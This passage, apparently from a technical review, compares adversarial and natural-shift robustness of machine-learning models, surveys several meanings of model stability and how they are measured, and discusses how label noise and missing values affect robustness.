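| Model | NIH images | Worst reweighting, up to 28.5 times | Worst small pixel changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "healthy" | 98.8% | 65.8% | 98.8% |
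| Right but fragile | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Both tests have the same mathematical form, but each model passes one and fails the other, so the shared form doesn't make robustness a single property.

Developers often let *Q* be any mixture of a few known groups, such as patients from different hospitals. The worst mixture consists entirely of the group with the highest loss, so training concentrates on that group. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, include this approach among methods for natural shifts. They note that in broad comparisons such methods gained little over ordinary training, often because they helped only with certain shifts.

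### From artificial to natural changes

Real models could still have both kinds of robustness, even though the mathematics doesn't require it. Taori and colleagues tested this by comparing models' robustness to natural shifts, using unmodified photographs from new sources, with their robustness to altered images. The alterations included 38 kinds of corruption, such as blur, noise and simulated fog, along with painting-style images and adversarial examples. Robustness to the altered images was at most a weak predictor of robustness to the natural shifts, and often little or none of it carried over.

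Among the techniques they examined, training on more varied data was the main one that helped with natural shifts. Training against attacks helped only on video, and in a narrower sense. It gave models positive effective robustness on two collections of nearly identical frames, but ResNet-50 networks trained this way were still less accurate on the difficult frames than ordinary ResNet-50 networks. On one collection, YTBB-Robust, the average effective robustness was 4.9 points and the loss of accuracy 0.7 points. The frames are natural, but they differ only slightly, and each model is scored on the frames it handles worst. The test therefore resembles an attack more than a change of hospital does, so some benefit from attack training is unsurprising.

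### How resisting attacks can make a natural shift worse

Moayeri and colleagues argue that training against attacks can make a model more vulnerable to some natural shifts. They distinguish core features, which determine the right answer, from spurious features, which are only correlated with it in the training data. In a photograph of a duck, the bird's shape is a core feature and the water behind it is a spurious one.

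A linear model shows how this can happen. Suppose a core feature and a spurious feature always have the same value in the training data. A model that gives the core feature a weight of 1 then makes the same predictions as one that gives each feature a weight of 0.5. If the attacker's limit ε applies to the overall size of the change, the most an attack can shift the output is ε times the square root of the sum of the squared weights. This is ε for the first model and 0.71ε for the second. Adversarial training therefore favours the second model, because an attacker has to split the same total change between two features. But if the spurious feature takes the opposite value to the core feature in a new place, the two contributions cancel and the second model's output is zero.

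If each feature can change by at most ε, the largest shift in the output is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. That is ε for both models, so dividing the weight among several features does not reduce the shift. The spurious feature has an advantage only if its values are larger. If they are three times as large, a weight of one third has the same effect on the prediction, and an attacker can shift the output by only ε/3. The metal token in the X-rays studied by Zech and colleagues might be such a feature, since small changes to pixel values would hardly hide a bright object. This is a conjecture, because Moayeri and colleagues did not test X-ray models.

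The researchers tested 20 adversarially trained ResNets on photographs. Half were trained against attacks with a limit on their overall size, and half against attacks with a limit on the change to each pixel value. In one test, they placed objects on new backgrounds, taken either from pictures of the same class or from random pictures. For an ordinary ResNet-50, random backgrounds reduced accuracy by 9.7% relative to backgrounds from the same class. For the ResNet-50 trained against the strongest attacks on overall size, the reduction was 18.9%. Nine of the ten models trained with the overall limit lost more accuracy than ordinary models, compared with five of the ten trained with the per-pixel limit. This difference matches the linear model's prediction.

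Moayeri and colleagues' comparison on ObjectNet, which contains photographs of household objects in unusual positions and settings, is less convincing. Adversarially trained models kept a smaller share of their ImageNet accuracy than ordinary models did, and Moayeri and colleagues take this as a sign that the models relied more on spurious features. But the straight line that Taori and colleagues found on a log-odds scale can produce the same pattern. If models with 76% accuracy on ImageNet reach 30% on ObjectNet, a line with a slope of one predicts about 17% for models with 60%. The share kept falls from 39% to 28%, although both models are on the line. The experiment with swapped backgrounds is better evidence, since only the background differs between its two sets of pictures.

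Moayeri and colleagues also added a spurious feature to CIFAR-10 images, a slight red or green tint that usually matched the class. The more often the tint matched the class, the more accurate the model was under attack, provided the test images had the same tints. Part of a model's resistance to attack can therefore come from a cue that may be missing in other data.

### When attack training helps with natural shifts

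Training against attacks doesn't always have this drawback. In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) studied artificial data with one core and one spurious feature. They trained a linear classifier, then trained a second on the same data altered to mislead the first. They tested both on data in which the spurious feature did not help predict the label. Standard adversarial training gave similar results.

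When the alterations were limited separately for each feature, they could make the classifier more accurate on the shifted data. This happened when the spurious feature matched the answer only moderately often, or when it matched often but the core feature separated the classes more clearly. When the spurious feature matched the answer often and also separated the classes more clearly than the core feature, the alterations made the classifier less accurate.

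Simple averages suggest why. Let the answers be +1 and −1, and suppose each feature averages 1 in the direction it points to. The core feature always points to the right answer, so its average in the direction of that answer is 1. If the spurious feature points to the right answer in 75% of cases, its average is 0.5. An attack that moves both features by 0.1 reduces the core feature's average by 10% and the spurious one's by 20%, so retraining shifts weight to the core feature. If the spurious feature is instead three times as strong and right 95% of the time, its average is 2.7. The same attack then reduces it by 4%, and retraining shifts weight to the spurious feature. This account is rough because the best classifier depends on more than these averages.

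These results qualify the findings of Moayeri and colleagues more than they contradict them, because both papers conclude that with a limit on each feature, the effect depends on the data. It is hard to predict which case a real dataset falls under because, as Wang, Pan and Wang acknowledge, it is difficult to measure how clearly a feature separates the classes in real images. Their theoretical comparison also used a very small attack limit of 0.01, so it may provide little evidence about strong attacks.

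### A comparison of 326 image classifiers

*Beyond Accuracy* makes the largest direct comparison, across 326 publicly available ImageNet models. It measures three kinds of robustness, each as accuracy on changed images divided by accuracy on clean ones. It tests adversarial robustness with two standard attacks, corruption robustness with defects such as blur or heavy compression, and out-of-domain robustness with five collections of pictures that include artistic renditions, sketches and silhouettes.

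The researchers then calculated rank correlations, which are 1 if two measures put the models in the same order, −1 if they put them in opposite orders, and near 0 if the orders are unrelated:

| Pair of measures | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Adversarial and out-of-domain | −0.08 |
| Adversarial and corruption | 0.01 |
| Corruption and out-of-domain | 0.80 |

Neither of the first two values differs significantly from zero, so in this collection a model's resistance to attacks is almost no help in predicting its performance on sketches or blurred photographs.

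The 0.80 doesn't show that robustness to natural shift is a single property either. Three of the five out-of-domain collections consist of stylised pictures, outlines and silhouettes, and Taori and colleagues count stylised pictures as artificial changes. None of the five resembles a change of hospital or camera. Boglioni and colleagues also found that language models that do well on one shifted dataset don't necessarily do well on another.

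*Beyond Accuracy* nevertheless concludes that adversarial training improves out-of-domain robustness. This conclusion comes from comparing 11 adversarially trained models with ordinary counterparts of the same or similar design. Comparisons of other kinds of training show why it can be compatible with a correlation near zero:

| Change from ordinary training | Adversarial | Corruption | Out-of-domain |
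|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (11 pairs) | 0.12 to 0.52 | 0.66 to 0.62 | 0.60 to 0.63 |
| A1, a long training recipe (19 pairs) | 0.12 to 0.47 | 0.50 to 0.06 | 0.52 to 0.31 |
| Training on images with text (24 pairs) | 0.18 to 0.10 | 0.62 to 0.60 | 0.56 to 1.00 |

The paired comparison estimates the effect of adversarial training on a given design. The correlation also reflects every other difference among the 326 models, including their training data. Models trained on images with text are weak against attacks but excellent on sketches, while models trained with the A1 recipe show the opposite pattern. Such models can hide a benefit of adversarial training, which only a small minority of the 326 had received.

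The correlation therefore depends on which models are in the collection. It was negative for convolutional networks, an older design, and positive for transformers. In a smaller collection, chosen to resemble one from an earlier study, adversarial robustness had a correlation of 0.65 with corruption robustness and 0.69 with out-of-domain robustness.

Measured resistance also depends on the choice of attack. Under AutoAttack, the stronger set of attacks, the A1 models scored only 0.05 and their ordinary counterparts 0.03, so most of the A1 models' apparent resistance disappeared. The paper reports that its statistically significant conclusions were the same with AutoAttack, but this doesn't show how much the two correlations near zero would change, since they were not significant.

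### What dividing by clean accuracy does

The rise from 0.60 to 0.63 in the paired comparison is not statistically significant, even by the paper's most lenient standard. It also depends on dividing by clean accuracy, which adversarial training lowered from an average of 82% to 74%, and a ratio can rise simply because its denominator falls. Multiplying each model's ratio by its clean accuracy gives its accuracy on the out-of-domain pictures. The average then falls from about 50% to 47%, with five of the adversarially trained models doing better than their counterparts and six doing worse. Accuracy on corrupted images falls further, from about 54% to 46%.

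Results varied widely even for a single design. An ordinary ConvNeXt-L network had an out-of-domain ratio of 0.67, while two adversarially trained versions from different research groups had ratios of 0.86 and 0.49. Training details evidently matter a great deal, and an average over 11 pairs does little to predict how another adversarially trained model will perform.

Adversarial training would not, on average, help someone choosing a model for sketches. It may still have improved effective robustness, because a model that loses eight points on clean images would ordinarily be expected to lose more than three on shifted ones. Confirming this would require fitting a line through the results of ordinary models on these five collections.

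### One property or several

The best argument for one general property is that both kinds of failure can come from models relying on the wrong features. A model that recognised a duck by exactly the features people use would cope with both a new background and changes too small for people to notice. Some evidence fits this idea. In *Beyond Accuracy*, models whose accuracy depended less on the background tended to be more robust to attacks (correlation 0.45), corruptions (0.64) and out-of-domain pictures (0.47). Adversarial training also made models rely much more on shape than on texture, as people do. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues suggest that attacks defined by something other than pixel distance could help with a more general kind of robustness.

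This is a reasonable description of an ideal model, but progress against attacks doesn't necessarily bring existing models closer to it in every respect. In the same 11 pairs, the accuracy lost by swapping backgrounds rose slightly with adversarial training, from about 6 points to 7. The difference was not significant, but it provides no evidence that adversarial training reduces reliance on backgrounds.

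For current models, the case that robustness is several properties is stronger than the case that it is one. The imaginary examples show that a model can pass one kind of test and fail the other, and training for one kind of robustness can harm the other through a known mechanism. The near-zero correlations are weaker evidence because they vary with the set of models compared. The two kinds of robustness are most likely to overlap when the natural change is small, as between neighbouring video frames. Overlap is less likely when a model is used in a new hospital, where the patients are different and often a different share of them are ill, because a test with altered pixels includes neither change.

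## What stability means and how it is measured

Doyle and colleagues give "model stability" as another name for robustness, but researchers use "stability" for at least three properties. A model can have one of them and lack another.

| Property | What should stay the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Performance stability | Average performance | The mix of cases the model meets |
| Training stability | The learned model | The training sample or the random seed |
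| Output consistency | The answer to each question | Wording and other details that should not matter |

Freiesleben and Grote allow almost anything to be the target or the modifier, so on their definition all three are kinds of robustness. The glossary's requirement of minimal performance deviation comes closest to performance stability.

### The smallest shift that breaks a limit

Most robustness tests start from a change, such as a new hospital, and measure the drop in performance. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, work in the opposite direction. The user sets the highest acceptable average loss, *y*, and the model's stability is the size of the smallest distribution shift that raises the loss that far:

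*I*(*y*) = min *D*(*Q*, *P*) over all distributions *Q* under which the average loss is at least *y*.

Here *P* is the distribution of the data at hand. In terms of the four-part definition, the user fixes the tolerance and calculates how wide a range of changes the model can withstand. Distributionally robust optimisation requires the user to choose the size of the shift in advance, which is hard. Most people find it easier to decide what error rate they can accept.

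The distance *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the patients fall into groups with shares *p*ᵢ in the old population and *q*ᵢ in the new one, *D* = Σ *q*ᵢ ln(*q*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ). It is zero when the shares are the same and grows as they differ more.

Suppose that models A and B both have an average error of 5%, and that a hospital accepts at most 10%. Model A errs in 5% of cases in every group of patients. Model B makes no errors for nine tenths of the patients but is wrong half the time about the remaining tenth, who have implants. No change in the mix of patients can raise model A's error above 5%, so its stability is infinite. Model B reaches the limit when patients with implants become a fifth of the total, since half of 20% is 10%. The divergence is then

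0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.9) ≈ 0.044.

This number is easier to interpret when converted to a probability. If a hospital draws *m* patients at random from the old population, the chance that their average loss reaches the limit is at most e^(−*mI*). For model B, this bound is about 1.2% with 100 patients and practically zero with 1,000. Model B is unlikely to exceed the limit by chance in a large random sample, but it would exceed it at a clinic that specialises in patients with implants.

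The search for the worst distribution multiplies each group's weight by e^(λ*R*), where *R* is the group's average loss, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The only unknown is λ, which must make the average loss equal *y*. For model B, λ is about 1.62, so patients with implants become 2.25 times as common relative to everyone else.

Models A and B differ in stability only because the calculation averages errors within groups. If it used each patient's own loss, 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the worst distribution would make misclassified patients twice as common. The divergence would then be 0.021 for any model with 5% error, including A and B. Namkoong and colleagues therefore test prediction models by averaging the error over people who share certain characteristics. The measured stability depends on the choice of characteristics, so if the hospital doesn't record implants,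 it cannot tell the two models apart.

The measure also covers only cases that are already in the data. A distribution that includes a new kind of patient has an infinite divergence from *P*, so the search excludes it. If the data come only from adults, model A's stability is still infinite even if it is wrong about every child.

Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021) note in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* that their measure has the same limit. Data from an emergency department cannot show how a model will perform in intensive care, where different things happen. Their measure finds the subpopulation of a given size with the highest average loss. For model B, the error is 50% in the worst tenth of patients and 10% in the worst half.

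Subbaswamy and colleagues also let the user hold part of the population fixed. A hospital, for example, might want to know what happens if its doctors order tests differently while its patients stay the same. In a trial with a real diagnostic model, the worst subpopulation under a general change of patients had a very different age distribution from the original. When only the ordering of tests could change, the age distribution stayed the same. Holding part of the population fixed makes the worst case more believable, provided the user knows which parts will stay fixed.

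### A forecast checked against later years

Namkoong and colleagues tested their measure on American survey data about people with low incomes. Taking the position of an analyst in 2015, they trained three models on 396 characteristics to predict whether a person had visited a doctor's office in the previous two weeks. They considered shifts in ten of the characteristics, such as employment, years of education and the number of home visits by health professionals. They set the limit at an error rate of 44%, about three times the most accurate model's. They then checked the models on data from later years, up to 2018.

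| Model | Error in 2015 | Stability | Performance in later years |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (boosted decision trees) | 14.87% | 0.638 | Fell substantially |
| Random forest | 15.29% | 0.709 | Stayed stable |
| Logistic regression | 15.03% | 0.965 | Stayed stable |

LightGBM and the random forest had nearly the same error in 2015, but their errors later diverged. LightGBM's predictions depended too heavily on the number of home visits, whose distribution changed a great deal. An ordinary test on 2015 data favoured LightGBM, but it ranked last on the stability measure for every limit between 28% and 50%.

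The measure predicted less well how much the models would differ. Logistic regression scored far above the random forest, but the two performed similarly in later years. The random forest scored only slightly above LightGBM, but their performance later diverged widely. With three models, a random guess would also have identified the worst one a third of the time. The ten characteristics happened to include home visits, and an analyst who had left them out in 2015 might have received no warning.

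A second test compared ways of scheduling jobs in a queue. A neural network trained on a simulator had an average cost about 2% lower than a simple rule's, but its stability was also slightly lower (0.225 against 0.236). When Namkoong and colleagues simulated five changes, such as a sudden rise in arrivals, the simple rule was more robust.

Reweighting cannot represent a faulty sensor or a mistyped age. *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (Blanchet, Cui and colleagues, 2024) extends the measure to such corrupted data. It assigns one penalty to altering an example and another to changing how common it is, then finds the smallest total penalty that raises the loss to the limit. If the penalty for altering examples is infinite, only reweighting remains, and the result is the measure of Namkoong and colleagues. With a finite penalty, model A would no longer have infinite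 stability, because small alterations could turn some of its right answers into wrong ones.

Blanchet and colleagues used the measure to compare neural networks that predict income. Adversarial training made a network more stable than ordinary training did, especially against corrupted data. A method that gives more weight to examples with a high loss did better against changes in the population. They caution that training against one kind of shift may not help with the other, which agrees with the evidence on attacks and natural shifts. The extension frees the user from choosing the size of the shift, but the user must now choose how heavily to weight each kind of change relative to the other, which is hardly more intuitive.

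### Uniform stability and generalisation

In learning theory, stability is a property of the training procedure. Olivier Bousquet and André Elisseeff defined a strict version, uniform stability, in 2002. *Generalization as a robust performance property of learning-enabled dynamical systems* (Fabiani, 2026) states it by comparing a model trained on *N* examples with one trained after any one of those examples is replaced. The procedure has uniform stability η if the losses of the two models never differ by more than η on any example, whatever the training set.

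This property limits the gap between training loss and expected loss:

1. Suppose one model's training set includes a certain X-ray, and another model's has a different X-ray in its place. The first X-ray is new to the second model, but the two models' losses on it differ by at most η. On average, therefore, a model's loss on new X-rays is at most η higher than on those it trained on.
2. This is an average over all possible training sets, and a particular one may be unlucky. But each example has little influence on the result, so large departures from the average are rare.

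If no loss exceeds *M*, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

expected loss − training loss ≤ η + (*N*η + *M*) √(2 ln(1/δ) / *N*).

With 100,000 examples, losses of at most 1, 95% confidence and η = 2/*N*, the gap is at most 0.023. With η = 0.01, the bound is about 7.8, which is useless because losses never exceed 1. The bound becomes small only if the influence of one example shrinks faster than 1/√*N* as the training set grows.

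Unlike Xu and Mannor's bound, this one doesn't depend on dividing the possible examples into cells, so a large number of pixels does not by itself make it useless. But it has a different weakness with large neural networks. A network that can memorise anything will learn a single mislabelled X-ray, so its loss on that X-ray is close to zero, while a network trained without the X-ray would have a high loss on it. η is therefore close to its maximum, even if the two networks agree about nearly all other patients.

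Fabiani separates η into how strongly one example disturbs a training step and how much later steps amplify or dampen that disturbance. In numerical experiments, fast training and low sensitivity to single examples were separate goals.

A uniformly stable training procedure can still produce a bad model. A procedure that always returns the same model, which answers "healthy" for every patient, has η = 0. The uniform stability bound, like Xu and Mannor's, assumes a single distribution, so if "model stability" in the glossary meant uniform stability, it would not cover a change of hospital.

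### Equal accuracy, different models

Suppose models C and D each judge whether the same 100 patients have pneumonia, and each is right about 90 of them. If both are wrong about the same ten patients, they agree about everyone. If C is wrong about patients 1 to 10 and D about patients 11 to 20, they disagree about 20 patients, although both have 90% accuracy.

Because C and D disagree, their accuracy can differ at another hospital. If patients like the first ten made up 30% of the total there, and patients like the second ten still made up 10%, C's accuracy would be 70% and D's would still be 90%. The hospital could not have used the original score to choose between them.

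D'Amour, Heller and colleagues describe a general form of this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. The linear model is a simple case, because it can rely on the core feature alone or on the core and spurious features together and do equally well on held-out data. Which model training returns may then depend on an arbitrary choice, such as the random seed, a number that determines the network's starting parameters and the order of its training examples.

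D'Amour and colleagues trained models that differed only in such choices and gave them stress tests. A stress test checks one behaviour, such as accuracy in a subgroup, accuracy on images from a different instrument, or whether an irrelevant change to an input alters the answer. The models had similar held-out scores but often performed very differently on the stress tests. This happened in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from patient records.

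Underspecification differs from a failure that all models trained on the same data would share. One model for diagnosing skin lesions relied on ink marks that surgeons had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks helped predict the answers in the training data, so any accurate model would probably have used them. Removing such a shortcut lowers the score on held-out data. In an underspecified problem, one of the equally accurate models may already behave well, and stress tests can help developers find it without giving up accuracy.

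Coakley and Gundersen (2026), in *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, examined the effect of the seed on a larger scale. They ran 186 experiments, each with 100 seeds and everything else fixed, for a total of 18,600 training runs. Some of the networks classified images and others forecast time series, such as traffic or the temperature of electrical transformers. Coakley and Gundersen call a model robust if its performance varies little between runs, which is a form of training stability.

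In the conference talk *Robust Deep Learning*, Boldyrev, Shevelev and Ratnikov (2025) use the word in almost the same way, but they vary the training sample as well as the seed. A constant model would also pass their test, so they search for models whose performance is both steady and good on average.

Coakley and Gundersen measured the spread of each set of 100 runs by its range, the difference between the best and worst results. For image classifiers, the range had no significant relationship with average error (a correlation of 0.21). For forecasting models the correlation was 0.42, so models with lower errors tended to vary less. Part of this correlation may be due to scale, since errors can vary more on a dataset where they are all large.

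Within a single model, however, average performance and stability tended to rise and fall together during training. After ten passes through the CIFAR-10 training images, a small ResNet had an average accuracy of 75.9% and a range of 11 points. After 200 passes, its average accuracy was 91.2% and its range was 1.2 points. A forecasting network called Autoformer became less accurate and less stable with more training. Stopping training when average performance was best gave a low or nearly the lowest spread in all four forecasting models.

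Coakley and Gundersen also counted unusually bad runs, those far outside the middle half of the results. Forecasting models averaged 2.8 per 100 runs and image classifiers 1.0. Most studies use only three to ten seeds. At the forecasting rate, five runs would include no unusually bad ones about 87% of the time, so researchers learn little about rare bad outcomes from the usual number of seeds.

A developer who sees a poor held-out score can discard the model, which limits the danger of a bad run to users. A model with a normal score but unusual errors is harder to detect, and this study compared only overall scores, which can hide such errors. Coakley and Gundersen cite earlier work by Pham and colleagues, which found that differences in how software and hardware carried out the same training changed overall accuracy by up to 2.9%, but accuracy for a single class by up to 52.4%.

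### Whether the same question gets the same answer

Output consistency is a property of a single trained model. For images, one way to measure it is to calculate how far an input can move before the model's answer changes. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) defines class stability as the average of this distance over the data distribution. The average can be high even when some images lie very close to the boundary between two answers, and it doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

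von Berg and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions about the data, that greater class stability leads to a tighter bound on the gap between training error and expected error. They also show that a classifier that fits noisy training labels almost perfectly can have high class stability only if it has a very large number of parameters, on the order of the number of examples times the number of input values. For CIFAR-10 that would be about 150 million, although the number may be much smaller if the images vary in only a few ways. In their experiments on CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits, wider networks were both more stable and more accurate.

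There is no such obvious distance between sentences, so researchers test language models by varying the wording. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with public weights on 100 questions from each of six datasets. The tasks ranged from judging whether a film review is positive to answering graduate-level science questions. Each question appeared in 24 configurations, which combined two phrasings, two numbers of worked examples, three levels of irrelevant characters and two settings for the randomness of the output. A model counted as consistent on a question only if all 24 answers were the same.

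Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in consistency across model-dataset pairs. On the film reviews, accuracy was 95% to 97% and consistency was 81% to 94%. Both were much lower on the science questions. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that robustness comes with mastery of a task, and that researchers may need to put less effort into measuring robustness separately.

Arithmetic explains only part of this relationship. A model with 100% accuracy in every configuration must be fully consistent. At 99%, a model gets an average of one question in 100 wrong in each configuration, so across 24 configurations at most 24 of the 100 questions can be affected, and consistency is at least 76%. But at 97% the guaranteed minimum is only 28%, far below the consistency the models achieved on the film reviews.

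Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also compare the results with a chance baseline, in which a model has the same probability of being right in each configuration, independently of the others. For the film reviews, the baseline consistency is 33% to 54%. The comparison is weak because we wouldn't expect errors to be independent. A model that doesn't understand a review will probably misjudge it in most phrasings.

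The 92.4% also comes largely from comparing easy datasets with hard ones, so it is a poor guide for choosing between two models for one task. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short texts, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b differed in accuracy by about one point, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of the questions and the smaller on 56%. Even on the film reviews, the least consistent model gave conflicting answers to 19%, a lot for a task it is supposed to have mastered.

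A model's performance can also be stable because it is consistently poor. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues support their conclusion with an existing benchmark of questions about tables, which measures robustness as how little a model's score varies between versions of a question. On its financial questions, Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest accuracy of 14 models, 4%, and the highest robustness, 0.63. The most accurate model had an accuracy of 47% and a robustness of 0.59.

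Ashury-Tahan and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only mild changes that preserve meaning, and left out closed models, strong attacks and tasks that involve tool use. Their evidence covers only this kind of output consistency, so their advice to measure robustness less is too broad. The seed study suggests that their conclusion doesn't extend to training stability, because more accurate image classifiers did not vary significantly less between seeds. The two studies don't contradict each other, because rewording a question for a fixed model is a different test from retraining the model.

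The evidence from AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, is less encouraging. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on two benchmarks. For one measure, they ran each task several times and scored its consistency as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of successful runs. This is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. For another, they divided accuracy after a change, such as a rewording or a failing tool, by accuracy before it. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose noticeably, but a combined score for consistency, robustness and the agents' ability to predict their own failures improved only slightly.

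Ashury-Tahan and colleagues could reasonably reply that agents have not yet mastered such tasks. But their conclusion would then be less useful to anyone who wants to use an agent now. A user also needs a way to tell when a task counts as mastered, and an average score is not enough for that.

*CoworkerBench* (2026), which tests agents as coworkers in an organisation, shows how much a single score leaves out. It reports how often an agent passes a task in one run, in all three of three runs, and in at least one of them:

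| Agent | One run | All three runs | At least one run | Mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 18.3% | 9.0% | 30.0% | 21.0% |
| Kimi K3.1 | 18.2% | 8.1% | 27.3% | 19.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 14.7% | 3.0% | 28.0% | 25.0% |

Kimi K3 had the same outcome in all three runs for 79% of the tasks, but for 70% that outcome was failure. GLM-5.3 solved almost as many tasks as Kimi K3 in at least one run, but only a third as many in all three. Both are among the weaker agents on the benchmark, where the best now passes about two thirds of the tasks in a single run.

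### Models that predict equally well but measure differently

Scientists also use models as measuring instruments, for example to infer a temperature from the readings of other sensors. Žliobaitė (2026) argues in *What Do Learned Models Measure?* that this use requires another kind of stability. A measurement is stable if all the models that a training procedure could legitimately produce give nearly the same value for the same observation. This kind of stability concerns differences between models that measure the same quantity, whereas robustness tests change the input to a single model.

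Two imaginary thermometers show why a low error isn't enough. When the true temperature is 0 degrees, the first shows 1 and the second −1. When it is 20 degrees, the first shows 19 and the second 21. Each is wrong by one degree both times, so their average errors are the same. But the first records a rise of 18 degrees and the second a rise of 22, so a scientist studying the change would get a different result depending on the thermometer.

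Žliobaitė found a similar pattern in real data. Two linear models estimated air temperature from partly different sets of chemical sensors. They had comparable errors on the training data and on data from a later period, and similar results when noise was added to the inputs. Their uncertainty estimates were about equally accurate. Yet the difference between their temperature estimates changed systematically with the true temperature, so it was not just random error.

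The experiment is small, and the two models used different sensors by design, which is a larger change than a new random seed and makes disagreement more likely. Institutions make similar changes, however, when they replace their equipment or model. If a hospital switches models halfway through a long study, a jump in the recorded values may come from the switch, even if both models passed the same accuracy and robustness tests. Žliobaitė recommends training several models and comparing their outputs. Agreement would not prove the models accurate, since they could all share the same error.

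## How data quality affects robustness

Several models may make the same error because they learned from the same mislabelled X-rays. Woods warns that a system with worse data is more likely to deviate from its usual performance. How far this is true depends on what is wrong with the data and whether the fault is in the training data, the test data or the inputs the system receives in use.

### The parts of data quality

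Four parts of data quality matter for robustness:

- Accuracy is how closely the recorded values and labels match the truth.
- Completeness is the share of values that are present. If a table should hold three measurements for each of four patients and two of the twelve are missing, its completeness is 5/6.
- Relevance is whether the data bear on the task as it is now. X-rays from a type of scanner that no hospital still uses may be accurate but irrelevant.
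- Coverage is whether the data include the kinds of case that the model will meet.

Anyone who knows the true values can measure a dataset's accuracy and completeness without knowing how it will be used. Relevance and coverage also depend on the use. For example, an accurate and complete collection of adult X-rays has poor coverage for a children's hospital.

Faults in the training data affect what a model learns, and faults in the test data affect the score its makers report. The inputs in use may also be faulty, however good the other data were. Budach, Feuerpfeil and colleagues (2022), in *The Effects of Data Quality on Machine Learning Performance*, separated these effects by damaging the training data, the test data or both, for 15 algorithms and nine datasets. (A journal version, by Mohammed, Budach and colleagues (2025), covers 19 algorithms.)

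### Wrong labels in the training data

Label noise is common in medicine because, as Balendran and colleagues note, labels may come from prescriptions, from experts who disagree or from software that reads reports. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues, 2025) lists the origin of the labels in seven collections with 816,183 chest X-rays. Three of them, including the NIH collection, hold 59% of the images between them, and all their labels came from software that applies fixed rules to radiologists' reports.

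To measure the damage, researchers corrupt a known share of the labels. Maurino (2025), in *How Data Quality Affects Machine Learning Models for Credit Risk Assessment*, swapped labels in the training part of a dataset of 28,637 loans, about a fifth of which ended in default. The test data stayed clean. The scores are F1, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*) and is high only when both are high:

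| Model | Clean labels | 30% swapped | 50% swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.24 |
| Logistic regression | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| Random forest | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| Neural network | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.30 |

The last column is less informative than it looks, because with two possible answers and half of the labels swapped at random, a label carries no information about the loan. Flagging loans by tossing a coin would give a precision of about 22%, a recall of 50% and an F1 of about 0.30, and none of the four models does better than that.

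Budach and colleagues found that flipping up to 20% of the training labels lowered most classifiers' F1 by no more than about 10%. But once the share of correct labels fell to 1/k, where k is the number of classes, the models did worse than guessing each class in proportion to its frequency.

Models can tolerate random label errors because the correct label usually remains the most common one. If 100 similar X-rays all show pneumonia and 20 have the wrong label, a model that learns the most frequent label is still right. Having more classes helps because the errors are spread over more wrong labels. *Architectural Robustness to Label Noise Using Variational Quantum Circuits* (2026) reports a test on PathMNIST, a set of tissue images in nine classes, with half of the labels flipped. Each wrong label then appears on about 6% of the images in a class, so the correct label is still eight times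 as common as any other. The paper's model kept an accuracy of 89.8%, compared with 58.0% for the best of the other methods tested.

When labelling errors cluster, the correct label may no longer be the most common one. If annotators always mistake the same kind of scar for pneumonia, the most common label for that scar is wrong, and more images labelled by the same people will not help. The paper on quantum circuits also tested noise that falls mainly on ambiguous images, but does not claim that its model outperforms the others under that noise.

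Real labelling errors are often clustered. Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, compared ten methods designed to tolerate label noise on seven medical datasets. Performance fell substantially when noise was heavy or came from real labelling. Some of these methods keep only the examples with a low loss early in training, assuming that mislabelled examples are harder to fit. But examples of a rare disease are also hard to fit, so such a method may discard correctly labelled examples that are important for training. Ma and colleagues identify the imbalance between common and rare classes as a persistent problem.

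The effect of data quality also depends on the type of model. In *Effects of Training Data Quality on Classifier Performance* (2026), researchers changed the labels of up to 95% of the genetic fragments used for training. The predictions of one classifier hardly changed, those of a random forest began to diverge at about 75%, and those of a neural network became erratic much earlier. Adversarial training is also sensitive to data quality. According to research cited by Tamponi and colleagues, low-quality data make it overfit and, in tests with weak attacks, make the resulting model look more robust than it is.

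### Missing and faulty values

In experiments by Budach and colleagues, missing values did the most harm when classifiers were trained on complete data and tested on data with gaps. As more test values were missing, performance fell faster than in the other cases, and eventually below that of a model that always gives the most common answer. The loss was smaller when the training data also had gaps, so training on less complete data made the models more robust to incomplete inputs. Classifiers trained with up to 40% of the values missing did not become significantly worse on complete data. One reason for the greater robustness may be that the researchers filled each gap with a placeholder, such as −1 for an age, which a model can easily misinterpret if the placeholder was not in its training data.

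Wrong input values during use had a more regular effect. Performance fell roughly linearly as the inputs became less accurate, so a user who can estimate input quality can also estimate the loss in performance. For images, the effect depends on the task. *Evaluating the Impact of Radiographic Noise on Chest X-ray Semantic Segmentation* (2025) reports tests with simulated quantum and electronic noise. Disease classification generally got worse gradually, but segmentation, in which a model assigns every pixel to a structure, failed almost completely.

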